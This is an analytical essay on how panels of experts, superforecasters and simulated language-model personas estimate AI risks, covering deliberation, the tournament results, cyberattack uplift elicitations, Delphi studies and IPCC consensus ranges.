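Who took part also affected the result. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger says that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks were negligible, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. The organisers of the 2023 study selected people because they disagreed, so it shows how committed opponents respond to one another and probably understates how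 much a more typical specialist would change their forecast.

### Whether they should have moved

Failure to converge can be a fault in the individual members even when it is useful to the reader. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is the right figure should estimate the risk at 1% or more (0.05 × 20%). The sceptics' final median of 0.12% implies a weight of at most 0.6% on the concerned group's view, even if the sceptics' own view implies no risk at all. That is a great deal of confidence on a question where nobody has a track record, especially after weeks spent with informed people who disagree. The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is consistent with giving the sceptics' figure a weight of about a fifth.

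The sceptics can reasonably answer that the organisers chose the concerned participants for their concern, so the existence of eleven such people was not news. A reader who commented on the institute's post suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because predicting a break with history takes more argument than predicting more of the same. Another reader agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. Both readers' points seem right, but they don't settle how much weight the concerned group's view deserves. They justify a low weight much more easily than one below 1%.

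The disagreement is valuable to anyone who has to use the estimates. A negotiated figure of 2%, close to the geometric mean of the two sides' odds, would have represented almost nobody's view in the 2023 project. Karger recommends running a decision with each group's figure. If the choice is the same both times, the disagreement doesn't matter for that purpose, but if it changes, the choice depends on an unsettled question. In Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, for example, the results depend heavily on whose forecasts he uses.

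### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each date separately) had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to each of four AI results. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

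| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results a less than 50% chance, so their central forecasts were too low on all four questions. No weighted average of the two groups' forecasts could have corrected this. Treating the gap between the groups as the range of plausible outcomes would have been wrong on every question.

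The ranges implied by each group's own forecasts captured the results much better than the gap between the two groups did. Seven of the eight probabilities in the table are above 5%, so central 90% ranges built from those forecasts would have contained the result. The exception is the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than seven out of eight suggests, because the four results share a cause. AI progressed faster than people expected, which pushed all four in the same direction.

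On the climate questions, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Again, the actual figures fell outside the range between the two groups' forecasts. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

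Overall accuracy was almost the same for both groups. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so keeping many different views and combining them afterwards helped accuracy far more than choosing the most accurate group. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

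These scores don't show which side is right about catastrophe. Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The two sides had also agreed more about near-term AI than about AI risk, so near-term results could not distinguish well between their views.

AI has since advanced well beyond the events in the table. In May 2026, ten months after the Olympiad result, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this was more than twice the figure from less than three weeks earlier. Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 now look more open than either group thought. For example, the superforecasters gave a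 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

### A panel that does not deliberate

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to last three years. Its members answer separately and don't debate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. They are a broader group than the tournament's experts.

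Experts and superforecasters on this panel often give similar forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The tournament's two groups already differed by a factor of 12 before any discussion, so the gap between them is not evidence that discussion drove them apart. The panel also has different experts than the tournament, its questions are often about less extreme events, and its members have seen several more years of AI progress.

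Experts and superforecasters moved closer together on one question without debating it. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports results for the 264 who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them therefore roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, much as the tournament's gap in percentage points did. Panelists could read the published results of earlier surveys, so some feedback may have reached them. Even so, the result suggests that views can converge during a debate for reasons other than the debate. Most individuals hardly moved, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer.

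Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts and superforecasters forecast similar progress but disagreed deeply in their written explanations.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation. Together these make up the linear pool's variance, but a range based on a typical expert's own percentiles includes only the first. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. If the half-and-half split holds for this question too, a distribution that also included the experts' disagreement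 would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

That question asked for the chance that most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. People who hold the same view of AI can give different answers if they disagree about what the panel will say. An earlier survey had a similar problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, showed that the panel's published figures for different speeds of AI progress were forecasts of what other panelists would say, not probabilities of those speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

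Conditional forecasts show where some of the uncertainty comes from. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two experts who agree on both figures could still give overall estimates as much as five times apart because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. A panel that asks only for the overall probability cannot distinguish this from a disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is. Progress can be observed within a few years, so this part of a panel's range may narrow even if its members still disagree about the danger.

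The panel's groups agreed closely but still underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters had. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but less than three weeks later METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour below the other two, with seven months of the year remaining.

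The panel's widest disagreements have been more informative. In 2025 it asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematical questions such as the Riemann hypothesis. The median for 2040 was 60%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. For 2030, a quarter of respondents gave at least 50% and a quarter gave 10% or less, a split that the median alone would not have shown. A solution by 2030 would be five times as likely under a 50% forecast as under a 10% one, and no solution by then would be 1.8 times as likely under the 10% forecast.

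## AI risk panels that recorded estimates before and after discussion

AI risk panels rarely publish the estimates their members gave before discussion, which are needed to see how discussion changed the panel's ranges. The most complete record comes from a small pilot by SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risks. Its experts gave a probability, talked for five minutes and gave another, and the paper's appendix lists every estimate. Within each of the two groups, the estimates nearly always moved closer together, but the groups stayed far apart on all but the easiest question. Two larger studies also ran in rounds but mainly published their final results.

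### Two groups and five puzzles

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to an AI model would succeed in making malware. The rise in that chance is an example of **uplift**, the amount by which access to an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then gave estimates for five puzzles from Cybench, a set of security exercises for testing AI models, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours for the hardest.

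The workshop followed a compressed version of the IDEA protocol. The organisers divided nine experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and enter a probability in a shared spreadsheet. They then saw their group's answers, discussed them for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise. Two experts left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question, leaving seven experts on the first two puzzles and five on the last three.

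The fourth puzzle shows most clearly how the three kinds of range can come apart. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Fourth puzzle | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's estimates | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 |
| Group B's estimates | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |
| Range within group A | 20 | 5 |
| Range within group B | 3 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18.2 | 25.3 |
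| Standard deviation of all five estimates | 12.4 | 14.0 |

Each group came closer to agreement, but the five experts as a whole moved further apart. Group A's two lower estimates rose towards its highest, which raised the group's average from 51.7% to 58.3%. This resembles group polarization, but nobody ended up above group A's original maximum or below group B's original minimum, so people could also have been deferring to one confident colleague.

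The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real operations are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither group heard the other's during the exercise. A single discussion among all five might have brought the estimates closer together, though the tournament suggests it might not have.

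### How often the groups moved apart

The gap widened on only two of the five puzzles, as these figures calculated from the appendix show.

| Puzzle | Group A's average | Group B's average | Gap between averages | Standard deviation of all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 30.0 to 28.3 | 41.8 to 27.0 | 11.8 to 1.3 | 17.9 to 1.7 |
| 2 | 43.0 to 41.5 | 27.4 to 27.7 | 15.6 to 13.8 | 10.4 to 8.1 |
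| 3 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 30.0 to 30.0 | 10.0 to 9.0 | 8.9 to 6.8 |
| 4 | 51.7 to 58.3 | 33.5 to 33.0 | 18.2 to 25.3 | 12.4 to 14.0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 70.0 to 71.7 | 37.5 to 38.0 | 32.5 to 33.7 | 18.2 to 18.6 |

On the third puzzle, group A's estimates went from 40%, 30% and 50% to 40%, 32% and 45%, while both members of group B stayed at 30%. The gap between the groups' averages shrank by one point. On the first puzzle, the gap almost disappeared because one member of group B went from 75% to 30%. This was the easiest puzzle and everyone else said 35% or less, so the 75% looks more like a misunderstanding than an opinion, and short discussions are especially useful for correcting misunderstandings.

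Averaged over the five puzzles, the gap between the two groups fell slightly, from 17.6 to 16.6 points. Without the first puzzle, it rose slightly, from 19.1 to 20.5. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that discussion drives groups apart. It is better evidence that discussion narrows the range of estimates within a group, which shrank in nine of the ten combinations of group and puzzle and was already zero in the tenth.

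The groups' estimates had diverged before the fourth puzzle. On the second, all four of group A's first estimates (35% to 55%) were higher than all three of group B's (25% to 30%). Only two of the 35 ways to divide seven people into groups of four and three would separate the high and low estimates completely, so a random division would do this about 6% of the time. The division was not random, and the more worried experts may have ended up in the same group because of where they worked. But the groups had also spent five minutes discussing the first puzzle, which may have been enough to make them interpret the second one differently.

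The pilot's most serious limitation as a before-and-after record is that only the first puzzle has estimates that no earlier discussion of a puzzle could have affected. One member of group B wrote beside their pre-discussion estimate for the hardest puzzle that an earlier discussion had persuaded them to ask whether the challenge was "representative of a real network environment", and to care less about its difficulty.

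The pilot also had only five experts, too few to represent the field, and five minutes of discussion is hardly long enough to explain a disagreement, let alone resolve one. It had no control group that answered twice without talking. The experts took the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. They also kept asking what the question assumed, such as how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some of the spread must have come from experts making different assumptions. Each expert gave a single probability rather than a range, so the pilot cannot show whether anyone became more or less sure.

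Even so, using two groups exposed a disagreement that a single group would have hidden. If SaferAI had run only group A, it would have reported that a model able to solve the hardest puzzle raises the criminals' chance from 25% to between 70% and 75%, an uplift of about 47 points. With only group B, it would have reported 38%, an uplift of 13 points. Either panel would have looked nearly unanimous. The average of all five experts, 58%, was 12 points from the nearest individual estimate. Murray and colleagues attribute much of the width of their published interval to the divergence between the groups. They sensibly conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the matter, because the experts disagreed about what solving puzzles implies for real attacks. Studies that directly measure how much a model helps people would provide evidence on that question.

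### Nine experts and a workshop

SaferAI's next study collected the intervals that the pilot had left out. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of cyberattack and put one of the models, for ransomware attacks on small firms, to a panel of human experts. They approached 43 people and nine accepted. The model has ten uncertain quantities, including how many criminal groups attempt the attack, how often they try in a year, their chance of succeeding at each stage and the damage when they succeed. Each expert had to estimate these at five levels of AI capability, answering IDEA's four-step question for each of the 50 estimates.

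The experts first gave estimates alone, with written reasons. Superforecasters then led an online workshop on the points of disagreement, and the experts gave second estimates afterward. In principle, this design records all the data needed to see how deliberation changed the experts' intervals, the spread between experts and the panel range.

The published analysis focuses instead on whether experts who disagreed with the group were also less sure. For each expert, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the width of the expert's intervals and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's intervals always got wider as their guesses got further from the average, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

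Murray and colleagues treat a high correlation as the rational response to disagreement between equally informed people. On that view, most of these experts took some account of being outliers and a few took almost none, like the participants in Heath and Gonzalez's experiments whose partners all disagreed with them. Murray and colleagues note that the correlation does not test calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth. It is also a flawed measure of good judgement, because an expert who alone knows a decisive fact should be far from the group and have a narrow interval, but would score poorly on this measure.

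The correlations may also be too high because the researchers describe the width and the distance as simple differences, and the quantities have very different units. An expert whose best guess is always 20% above the group's average, and whose interval always extends 40% either side of that guess, is equally unsure about everything. But for a probability of 0.3 both the distance and the width are tiny, while for a payment of $550,000 both are huge. Ranking the raw figures for all the quantities together gives a correlation of 1. Unless the researchers adjusted for scale, the average of 0.38 would mean that experts took even less account of their own disagreement than the figure suggests.

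Experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack varied widely, and the spread grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The spread in their probability estimates stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a stage of the attack already succeeds 60% of the time, no expert can raise that by a factor of more than 1.7, but one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another ten times as many. A panel that wants to know where its members disagree should therefore look at the unbounded quantities first.

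The paper does not compare the human panel's two rounds of estimates. It does not give the experts' interval widths before and after the workshop, or the panel range that the first estimates would have produced. It also does not specify which round the correlations come from.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared SaferAI's human panel with panels of language models and analysed both rounds of the human estimates. (This is a different Lorenz from the one who ran the Zurich experiment with students.) The spread within the human panel, by the paper's measure, fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second.

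That fall would matter for SaferAI's final range because of how the estimates were combined. SaferAI drew each simulated outcome from the distributions of one randomly chosen expert, which amounts to a linear pool, so disagreement between the experts widens the result. If the measure of spread behaves like a standard deviation, the part of the pool's variance that comes from disagreement fell by about 43%, since (0.55/0.73)² is 0.57. But if the workshop also made the experts less sure, as the New Zealand workshop did, the pool could have stayed as wide as before. Neither team reports whether that happened.

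### The 272-expert Delphi

The largest of these exercises, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons. It ran three rounds of questionnaires between September and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163.

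For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The spread of points records each expert's own uncertainty, which a single best guess would not show. It ranges from complete certainty, with all 100 points on one level, to no view at all, with 20 points on each.

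Averaging the experts' points for each level gives the panel's distribution, which is again a linear pool. A chart of this distribution cannot show whether the experts are individually unsure or disagree with one another. If five experts are unsure and each put 20 points on every level, the average is 20 points per level. The average is the same if five experts are certain but contradict one another, each putting all 100 points on a different level.

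Saeri and colleagues report that the typical expert's average severity estimate was around "substantial", but experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic". The experts disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI or the concentration of power, than about risks like cybercrime, where past losses give estimates a starting point.

### What 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] measures

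AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if governments and companies add no new safeguards. This interval is not the range within which the experts thought the chance lay.

The 21.5% figure is the average of the experts' individual probabilities, and the researchers calculated its interval by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new panel of the same size at random from the actual experts, allowing the same expert to be drawn more than once, and calculated each panel's average. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. It measures only sampling error, so with four times as many experts who disagreed just as much, it would be about half as wide, roughly 19% to 24%.

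The width of the interval shows roughly how much the experts disagreed. A 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard errors, so a width of 9.5 points implies a standard error of about 2.4. About 120 experts listed this risk among their areas of expertise, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation between experts of about 27 points, or about 24 if a fifth of them had dropped out. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that most experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. For example, if four fifths of them had said 8% and the rest 75%, the average would be 21.4% and the standard deviation 26.8 points, close to the 27 estimated from the interval.

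That invented panel would have a median of 8%. The study's most quoted finding, that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, is based on averages. If the real answers are similarly skewed, many of those 18 risks might have medians below 10%. There are good arguments for using the average when nobody knows which expert to trust, but it may not reflect the typical expert's view.

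The number of experts also affects the width of the interval. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21.0% and the interval ran from 15.1% to 27.5%. This was nearly a third wider than the interval for dangerous capabilities, mostly because only 84 experts knew this subject. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

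### What the rounds did to severity

The effect of the three rounds on these estimates is unknown. The paper and the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the final severity ratings. The written results in the supplements describe the sample, definitions and final ratings, but don't compare severity between rounds. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, and the comparison would be simple if the files separate the rounds. It should include only people who answered in every round, because 58 experts dropped out.

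The design gives some reasons to expect small changes. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments and a summary of them. But the survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged was easiest. The supplements' examples of feedback cover vulnerability ratings in the second and third rounds but severity ratings only in the third, so the experts may have had only one chance to react to one another's views on severity.

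The experts saw comments that disagreed with each other. In the example for misaligned AI, some people expected large cyberattacks by autonomous systems, while others thought that AI has no goals of its own. Reading both views could lead an expert on either side to spread their points more widely. It could equally leave everyone's estimates unchanged, as sharing reasons did in RAND's tests.

The study tested for consensus only on its other questions, which asked how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers on a 5-point scale to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, though a supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

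That contrast is partly arithmetic. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the item is already close to meeting the second requirement. If the median is 3, far fewer of the answers may be 3. For example, the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, but only a fifth of them are 3. Saeri's team applied no such test to severity because it had collected distributions, and the test would have discarded what made them valuable.

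### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow and expensive. The 50 estimates for SaferAI's ransomware model took weeks or months of the experts' time, and the project still needed estimates for eight more models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that few people are expert in both AI and a particular risk. They therefore tried using language models as estimators. These simulated panels are also useful for studying deliberation, because researchers can rerun them, change one feature at a time and read the reasoning behind every revision.

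Lorenz and Fritz built five-member panels from copies of a single model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. Each panelist received the same evidence but a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave an estimate with reasons. A mediator, also a copy of the model, summarised the answers without attributing them, and the panelists then answered again. The researchers ran these panels on the questions from SaferAI's nine-expert study and compared the spread of estimates within each panel.

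| Panel | First round | Second round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with five personas | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 with five personas | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were so close together at the start that feedback could narrow them only slightly. The Opus panel's spread was two thirds of the human spread at the start and about a third at the end.

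Feedback reduced the differences between models much less than the differences between personas. Personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. The result was similar in SaferAI's pilot, where the groups also saw only their own answers. Each panel settled its internal differences, but the larger disagreement between panels barely changed.

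On some questions, panels run on different models gave very different estimates. For the number of criminal groups that would attempt the attack with the most capable AI, the final median was 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel, 175 for the Opus panel and 30 for the human experts. The two simulated panels' first-round averages, 27 and 176, were almost the same as their final medians. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but disagreed widely about how much these would hold attackers back. A user who ran only one panel would have seen five simulated experts in fair agreement, with no hint that another model's answer differed by a factor of more than six.

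### An outlier who was right

A question about ransom payments shows how feedback can remove a correct estimate. According to SaferAI's worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only the victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way. But the wording also allowed an average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays, which is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000. In each model panel, four of the five panelists started from the lower figure.

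In the Opus panel, the first estimates for the least capable AI were $575,000, $180,000, $175,000, $170,000 and $170,000. The mediator reported the minimum, the average of $254,000 and the maximum, and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The panelist who had read the question correctly then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the panelist who had read the question correctly kept its figure and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of a payment.

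The GPT-5.1 panel's wider spread was useful because it revealed a problem with the question, even though the Opus panel's closer agreement would usually count as the better result. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Organisers could also catch this kind of error in human panels by asking outliers for their reasons and checking whether they answered the same question as the others before showing anyone an average.

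### Why the models agree more than people do

Simulated experts have the same training and briefing and differ almost only in a paragraph of instructions, whereas nine cybersecurity professionals have worked on different incidents and read different reports. The simulated experts' specialist personas added little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot with five identical superforecasters in place of the five specialist personas, the panel's average estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, while SaferAI's two human groups differed by 16.6.

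By the earlier formula for correlated errors, if the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.95, their estimates will have less than a quarter of the spread of estimates from five independent experts with the same ability, but the typical error of their average will be only 2% smaller than a single persona's.

Across both rounds, about half of the models' written explanations cited the panel's average or the mediator's summary, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' explanations. The first round had no feedback to cite, so nearly every model explanation in the second round must have mentioned it. The human experts also moved towards the average, as the fall in their spread shows, but they rarely said so, and their written reasons alone would have suggested that the group's figures had no influence.

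It is unclear whether the second round improved the models' estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used a single round when they tested their method on known results, asking panels to predict how often various AI agents solve security exercises. The two main models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the truth between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the set of exercises, so the averages were good but the ranges were less reliable. The researchers recommend treating first-round spread and disagreement between different models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. Dalkey had found the same about first-round spread among students at RAND.

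SaferAI's simulated experts, five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered only once because early trials of a second round had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates. Their estimates varied less than those of the nine human panelists. Their probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk implied by the simulated estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of that implied by the human ones. The human estimates had longer tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for abilities that nobody had yet observed. The simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

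Ranges that are too narrow can distort a risk estimate even if the best guesses are fine. In two of SaferAI's nine models, giving attackers the best AI then available appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder these attackers, but Murray and colleagues also trace the result to the intervals for attacks with AI, which were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without it. For quantities, SaferAI's method calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely 5 million dollars, with a range of 1 to 60 million. The mean is then 13.5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to 6 million for attacks with AI but gives a range of only 3 to 12 million, the mean falls to 6.5 million, about half as much, even though the expert thinks AI makes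 a typical attack more damaging.

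## Advisory reports and red-team findings that require agreement

The panels described so far published numbers, even when they left out the first round. Governments more often receive a text that dozens of experts have agreed to sign, and AI companies have to settle on one rating for how dangerous a model is. Combining many opinions into one statement can narrow or widen the published range without anyone changing their mind.

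### How an agreed text narrows or blurs a range

Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson described the narrowing in a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*. In their example, most members of a group think that a quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. If an author drafts a range of 1 to 100, the majority can object that the evidence for the upper part is weak. The author then cuts the range to 1 to 10, the values everybody accepts as possible. The published range is the overlap of the members' ranges, so it can't be wider than the narrowest of them, even if that one is overprecise. The three experts' ranges in the opening cyberattack example do not overlap, so that group would have to leave the figure out.

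A text can also become vaguer until every member can accept it. Suppose one member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. The first objects to "a substantial risk" and the second to "very unlikely", but both can sign "cannot be ruled out". Somebody who thought the chance was 60% could sign that too, so readers learn almost nothing about what the members believe.

The result depends on the objection that the chair treats as decisive, as the essay's example shows.

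| What the members must accept | Published result |
|---|---|
| Every value in the range is plausible | 1 to 10 |
| No member's plausible values are missing | 1 to 100 |
| The wording does not contradict anyone | "Potentially very large" |

Larger groups find it harder to agree on anything definite. Suppose each of 40 members has a 90% chance of accepting a sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 accept it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If only 36 members need to accept it, the chance rises to about 63%. Real members influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a report's content can depend on how the group defines consensus.

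### The sea-level range of 2007

The best-documented case comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In 2001 it projected that sea level would rise by 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, a range about half as wide. The IPCC attributed the narrowing mainly to better information about some of the contributions to sea-level rise. But the 2007 range left out rapid changes in ice flow. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently begun to flow faster into the sea, models could not reproduce this well, and the IPCC judged that it understood the process too poorly to say how likely a large rise was.

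In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policy-makers had then anchored on those numbers. Since governments now accepted the basic science, the researchers thought it equally important to explain the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. The interviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* similarly said that the IPCC sometimes omits hotly debated items to get its main points across.

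Defenders of the report replied in a letter to *Science* in January 2008. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they called several of the critics' statements misleading, and the dispute centred on whether a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise. The 2007 text partly supports the defenders. The IPCC disclosed the omission beside the figures, said that the upper end would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if ice flow increased in step with warming, and declined to give an upper bound, so it did not present 0.59 metres as the worst case.

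The defenders are right about disclosure, but the critics better explain how people use such reports. An engineer designing a sea wall can copy 0.59 metres from a table, but cannot put "larger values are possible" into a calculation. Still, it was reasonable not to invent a number, since no accepted model could supply one.

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others returned to the problem in a 2019 book, *Discerning Experts*, which examined assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how quickly they may develop. One cause they identified was that scientists feel they need to speak with a single voice, because many fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance. They found no evidence of fraud or deception, and no reason to doubt that the assessments reflected the views of the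 expert communities.

Not all critics of consensus-seeking think the IPCC is too cautious. The climatologist Judith Curry, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, recalls in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus* (2019) that she had long attacked the practice. According to *Scientific consensus-seeking*, some political philosophers accuse assessments like the IPCC's of masking legitimate disagreement, an objection that would apply whichever way the hidden opinions leaned.

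### What private estimates added

Researchers can get numbers for a poorly understood process by asking experts individually. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, who devised the classical model, collected estimates from 22 specialists. The table gives the specialists' combined estimates of how much the ice sheets alone will add to sea level by 2100.

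| Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The last figure is three times the top of the 2007 range, although that range covered every source of sea-level rise except rapid ice flow. The two aren't directly comparable, because the 2007 scenarios mostly assumed less warming and the specialists had twelve more years of observations. Some of the extra width therefore reflects new evidence rather than the change of method. Even so, the method produced a number for rapid ice flow, which the 2007 text had described only in words. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider scenarios in which the total rise exceeds 2 metres this century.

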